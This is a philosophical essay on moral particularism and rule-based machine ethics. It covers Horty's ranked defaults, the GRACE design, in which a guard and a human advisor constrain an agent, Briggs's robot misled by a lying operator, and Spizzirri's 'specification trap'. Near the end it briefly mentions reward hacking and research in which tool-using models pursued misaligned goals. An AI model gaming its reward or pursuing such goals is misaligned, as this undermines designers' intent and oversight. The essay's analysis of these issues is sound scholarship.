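*Particularism* is the view that morality is not best understood through principles. Its most radical defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, argues from *holism about reasons*, the view that a fact that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it at a party but a reason not to make it at a funeral. The article traces particularism's appeal to the observation that moral principles commonly have exceptions, which often have exceptions too.

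Suppose Ann tells Ben that her mother needs an operation, and he promises her £500 towards it. His promise is a reason to pay. But if Ann's mother is healthy and Ann invented the operation to get the money, the promise seems to give Ben no reason to pay. One could even argue that it counts against paying, because the payment would complete Ann's fraud, whereas without the promise it would just be a gift. If Ben then discovers the lie and tells Ann he will keep his promise anyway, because he knows she is in debt, he seems to be bound again.

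Tsu argues directly that finite rules cannot cover all such cases. He is arguing against the philosopher Barbara Herman, who holds that people see what matters morally through "rules of moral salience", which pick out features such as lying or stealing. Human minds are limited, so these rules must be finite. But any feature can matter in the right context, so the features that can matter are potentially infinite. The colour of a man's shoelaces matters if he has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow ones, and it can matter that an act takes place on a Tuesday if a friend's funeral is that day.

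One could reply that a single rule about keeping promises covers shoelaces and everything else anyone could promise, just as one frame axiom covered every block. Tsu answers that a tired man may be committed to the rule and still not notice his shoelaces. That is true, but it shows only that having a rule doesn't guarantee noticing what falls under it. To show that no finite set of rules is enough, Tsu would need morally relevant features that none of the rules cover. Richard Holton makes this stronger claim in his "principled particularism", which holds that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

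### Reasons as ranked defaults

The strongest reply to Dancy comes from the philosopher John Horty, who represents reasons as default rules with priorities. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) summarize his approach, in which a theory of reasons has three parts, ⟨W, D, <⟩. W contains the facts, D contains the defaults, and < ranks the defaults for cases where they conflict.

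Let P ⇝ Q mean that P is a reason for Q. Ben's case then needs three defaults:

δ₁: promised ⇝ pay
δ₂: promised ∧ fraud ⇝ ¬pay
δ₃: promised ∧ fraud ∧ affirmed ⇝ pay

with the ranking δ₁ < δ₂ < δ₃. Here *affirmed* means that Ben renewed his promise after discovering the lie. The facts *trigger* a default if they entail its condition. A triggered default *defeats* a lower one if their conclusions conflict.

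| Facts | Triggered | Undefeated | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben promised | δ₁ | δ₁ | Pay |
| Ben promised, Ann lied | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ | Don't pay |
| Ben promised, Ann lied, Ben affirmed | δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ | δ₃ | Pay |

Someone who thinks that fraud merely cancels the promise can replace δ₂ with a rule that switches δ₁ off. Then, if Ann lied and Ben did nothing further, no conclusion about paying follows, so he may pay or not.

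In the table, the same fact counts for paying in one case and against it in another, although the rules never change. Holism about reasons is therefore compatible with a finite set of rules, and Dancy needs a further argument to get from holism to particularism.

These defaults are not exceptionless principles, which are what Horgan and Timmons doubt. But if δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the only rules that bear on the matter, they reduce to a principle without exceptions:

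Ben ought to pay ↔ promised ∧ (¬fraud ∨ affirmed)

This resembles Reiter's step from effect axioms to a successor state axiom and requires the same completeness assumption. The principle is true only if nothing else can cancel or restore a promise.

Many other things can too. Ann might have threatened Ben, or he might have been drunk. She might have told the story in good faith because her brother had deceived her, or lied only about the date of a real operation. Under the rules above, Ben must pay in each of these cases unless the author counts it as fraud. Anyone who adds a default for one case must also rank it against the other defaults. Twenty defaults form 190 pairs, and each pair that can conflict may need a ranking.

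A shorter rule is that a promise binds unless the other person obtained it wrongfully. This covers threats as well as fraud, but someone has to judge what is wrongful, and the rules were supposed to replace that kind of judgement. The list of exceptions is still open-ended, but it is now part of the meaning of "wrongfully", as it was with "undue" delay in the auction contract.

So Horty's method answers the argument from holism, but it doesn't answer Holton's claim, because it only moves the open list into the defaults and their ranking. Any written theory may still be missing a default. But particularists haven't proved that the list is endless, because endless examples could all come from a short list of underlying considerations that nobody has managed to state.

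### A therapy assistant that learns its reasons

Jahn and colleagues build Horty's defaults into GRACE, a design for keeping an AI agent within moral limits. They object that most agents use a single decision procedure both to apply moral limits and to pursue a task, so nobody can inspect or dispute the moral part separately. In GRACE, a Moral Module uses ranked defaults to derive which types of action are permissible, and a separate Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action. A Guard then blocks the action if it doesn't belong to a permitted type. A "Moral Advisor", such as a human overseer or an expert committee, can object to what the agent did and give a reason, which becomes a new default.

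The paper's example is an imaginary therapy assistant with two defaults. One is to protect private data, and the other, which ranks higher, is to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private and they have expressed no wish, so the Moral Module derives only that the assistant must protect it. The assistant can't call for help without revealing the location, so it does nothing.

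The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds this as a third default and ranks it above every default that the message triggered, which in this case is only the one about privacy.

The patient then sends a similar message and asks the assistant not to intervene. The default about harm conflicts with the one about wishes, and nothing ranks them because this conflict has not come up before. Both reporting the risk and respecting the wish are therefore permissible. The choice between them is the most important moral question in the example, but it passes to the Decision-Making Module, which was meant to handle everything except morality. The module might estimate how serious the danger is, but it might also just choose whatever best serves the therapy.

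An advisor could fix this ranking too, and Jahn and colleagues intend the theory to grow in this way. They consider an exhaustive list of rules infeasible for therapy and expect new situations to bring new defeaters. They also expect what counts as a reason to stay mostly stable, so that these additions don't undermine the theory. Dancy would dispute that reasons are this stable. A more immediate problem is that the advisor adds a missing default after seeing the agent behave badly, which would have been too late in the case of the first message.

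The paper works through the therapy example by hand. It cites two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the design is feasible. A planned evaluation will measure how much moral guidance reduces an agent's performance, how reliably the agent follows the rules, and how well the system takes advice from real people.

### A robot with one rule

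Even a complete moral theory would be useless to an agent with the wrong facts. Briggs (2012) illustrates this in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* with an imaginary robot whose only moral rule is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. One tower, which is red, belongs to someone who is away, and the operator owns the others.

A robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower of cans. The operator then tells it to turn towards the tower and go straight, and it drives into the cans. Like Dennett's R1, it does not infer what its action will do. The programmer can add a rule that driving into a tower destroys it, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. If the robot can also repaint towers and identifies their owners by colour, the operator can tell it to paint the red tower green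 first. A robot that checked for every possible trick would be too slow to use.

Briggs then lets the operator lie. The first version of the robot believes the operator's claim that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green. The second trusts its sensors but believes the claim that the owner has given the tower away. The third stops believing the operator after any unethical order, which makes it useless to an honest person who has forgotten which tower is which. To tell a liar from an honest person, the robot has to work out whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the order will do, and still wants it done.

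Other researchers in machine ethics had assumed that such inputs were available. For example, a program that applies rules about lethal force may take as given whether a soldier is surrendering. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed letting an identified operator override a weapon's ethical controls, with a record of who did so. Briggs notes that this would also help if the controls became overloaded. But it would not protect against deception by the operator.

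The first half of this thought experiment is dated, because a current language model could infer without special rules that driving into a tower of cans will knock it over. The lie about ownership remains difficult, because the robot can't tell who owns the tower from anything in the room. The example doesn't support particularism, since the robot's one moral rule is correct and complete throughout. Briggs thinks nothing in principle prevents a solution to these problems, though it may be far off.

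### When the meaning of a term changes

Briggs's operator gives the robot false beliefs about who owns a tower, but the meaning of ownership doesn't change. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that AI systems will change the meaning of moral terms. His *extended frame problem* is that any fixed encoding of values will eventually stop fitting the situations the system creates by operating, because nobody can anticipate what will be relevant in them.

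His best example is consent. Designers train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval, before it does anything consequential. Users gradually come to trust the assistant, partly because training has favoured behaviour that builds trust, and they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Approval used to be a reliable enough sign of free choice, but it no longer is, and the encoding covers only approval.

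This differs from both of the older problems. Suppose the assistant has a perfect theory of action and solves the logical frame problem, correctly predicting that the user will approve a payment and which of the user's other affairs will stay the same. Suppose it also solves the relevance problem by retrieving, at the right moment, the fact that the user is approving only because of the trust the assistant has built up. It still has to determine whether this approval counts as consent, and another fact about the user wouldn't settle that. In the situation calculus, the value of the fluent consent(x, s) can change, but its definition stays the same. Spizzirri argues that the definition may change too.

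But the meaning of consent probably has not changed in his example. Courts have long set aside gifts made under the undue influence of a trusted adviser, so perhaps consent always required freedom from manipulation, and explicit approval was a convenient substitute. If so, the designers left out a condition, which is the qualification problem again. Spizzirri's other main example, an assistant whose clear explanations don't reflect how it reached its answers, has the same weakness, since people gave plausible but false accounts of their reasons long before computers. His claim that machine-written text has raised new questions about honesty is stronger, because nobody had to decide whether a writer should disclose a machine's help before machines could write.

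Spizzirri also counts *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as an instance of the extended frame problem. This stretches the term too far, because a robot that breaks a vase to save two steps hasn't changed what anything means.

Spizzirri treats the extended frame problem as one of three parts of the "specification trap". The second is that facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose. The third, which he takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. He argues that the remedies for these problems undermine each other. For example, a designer can keep conflicting values as separate objectives instead of combining them into one score, but this doesn't help for long if the objectives change meaning. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove that every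 fixed scheme must fail.

Spizzirri argues that retraining doesn't solve the problem, because people's new preferences come "in the old conceptual vocabulary" and the system still works towards a fixed target between updates. The claim about vocabulary is too strong. People who supply new data live in the changed world and can learn new distinctions. Spizzirri himself explains manipulated consent in plain English, and a later training set could include that explanation. Retraining can therefore pass on a new concept once somebody has noticed that it is needed.

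The target stays fixed between updates, but how much this matters depends on how much the world changes in the meantime. Spizzirri says that frequent updates can keep the gap tolerable, but he expects them to fail when a system's ability to exploit the gap grows faster than its designers can update it. That is an empirical claim, and his main evidence doesn't address it directly. He cites 2025 research in which models with access to tools pursued misaligned goals more often than ordinary tests would suggest. This shows that behaviour can change in a new setting, but not that the concepts changed their meaning.

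His alternative is an "open specification", in which a system continually revises its values and the concepts behind them as it interacts with people. He admits that others might manipulate this process. In Briggs's room, for example, an operator who could persuade the robot to adopt a new concept of ownership would no longer need to lie about the tower.

Spizzirri concedes that a fixed specification is often adequate for tools that have a bounded task and people monitoring them. This seems right for a program that tracks a cooperative's debts, since nothing it does changes what a debt is. A therapy assistant is a harder case because, although it has one task and an advisor watching it, it also builds the kind of trust that caused the problem with consent. It therefore seems better to ask whether using a system changes what its terms should cover than to ask how narrow its task is.

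### Finite, foreseeable and computable rules

The claim that moral relevance can't be written as rules may mean that no finite set of rules is correct, that nobody can write the rules in advance, or that no computer can follow them. The arguments above support some of these claims much more strongly than others.

Holton's particularism is the claim that no finite set of rules can capture morality, and Tsu's argument is the most direct attempt to prove it. Rules with variables weaken that argument, and holism about reasons doesn't establish the claim either. Horgan and Timmons make the claim somewhat more plausible by arguing that people could master morality even if it were true. The claim also concerns principles, which have to explain why acts are right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports general agreement that a huge disjunction linking natural facts to moral ones would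 not count as a principle, even if the disjunction were true. So a neural network with billions of weights could in theory judge every case correctly without anyone having found a finite set of principles.

The claim that nobody can write the rules in advance has better support. The therapy assistant lacked a default about harm because its designers hadn't included one, and Spizzirri's examples show how a system's own success can create cases that its designers didn't consider. The full list of rules might be finite, and even short, but people might still discover parts of it only when a case goes wrong.

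The claim that computers cannot follow the rules has the least support. It would depend on something like Fodor's view of computation, which the success of language models has put in doubt. Briggs describes serious practical obstacles but considers them solvable. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Principled Ethics* sketches an algorithm for moral deliberation in which the agent checks whether it has missed anything, starts again if it notices a new feature, and recalls the principles it has followed in similar cases. The sketch does not explain how the agent notices the new feature, which is the relevance problem. Some rules are also easy to write down but too demanding for any computer to follow exactly. For example, applying "Do whatever will produce the most happiness" exactly would require predicting every consequence of every available act.
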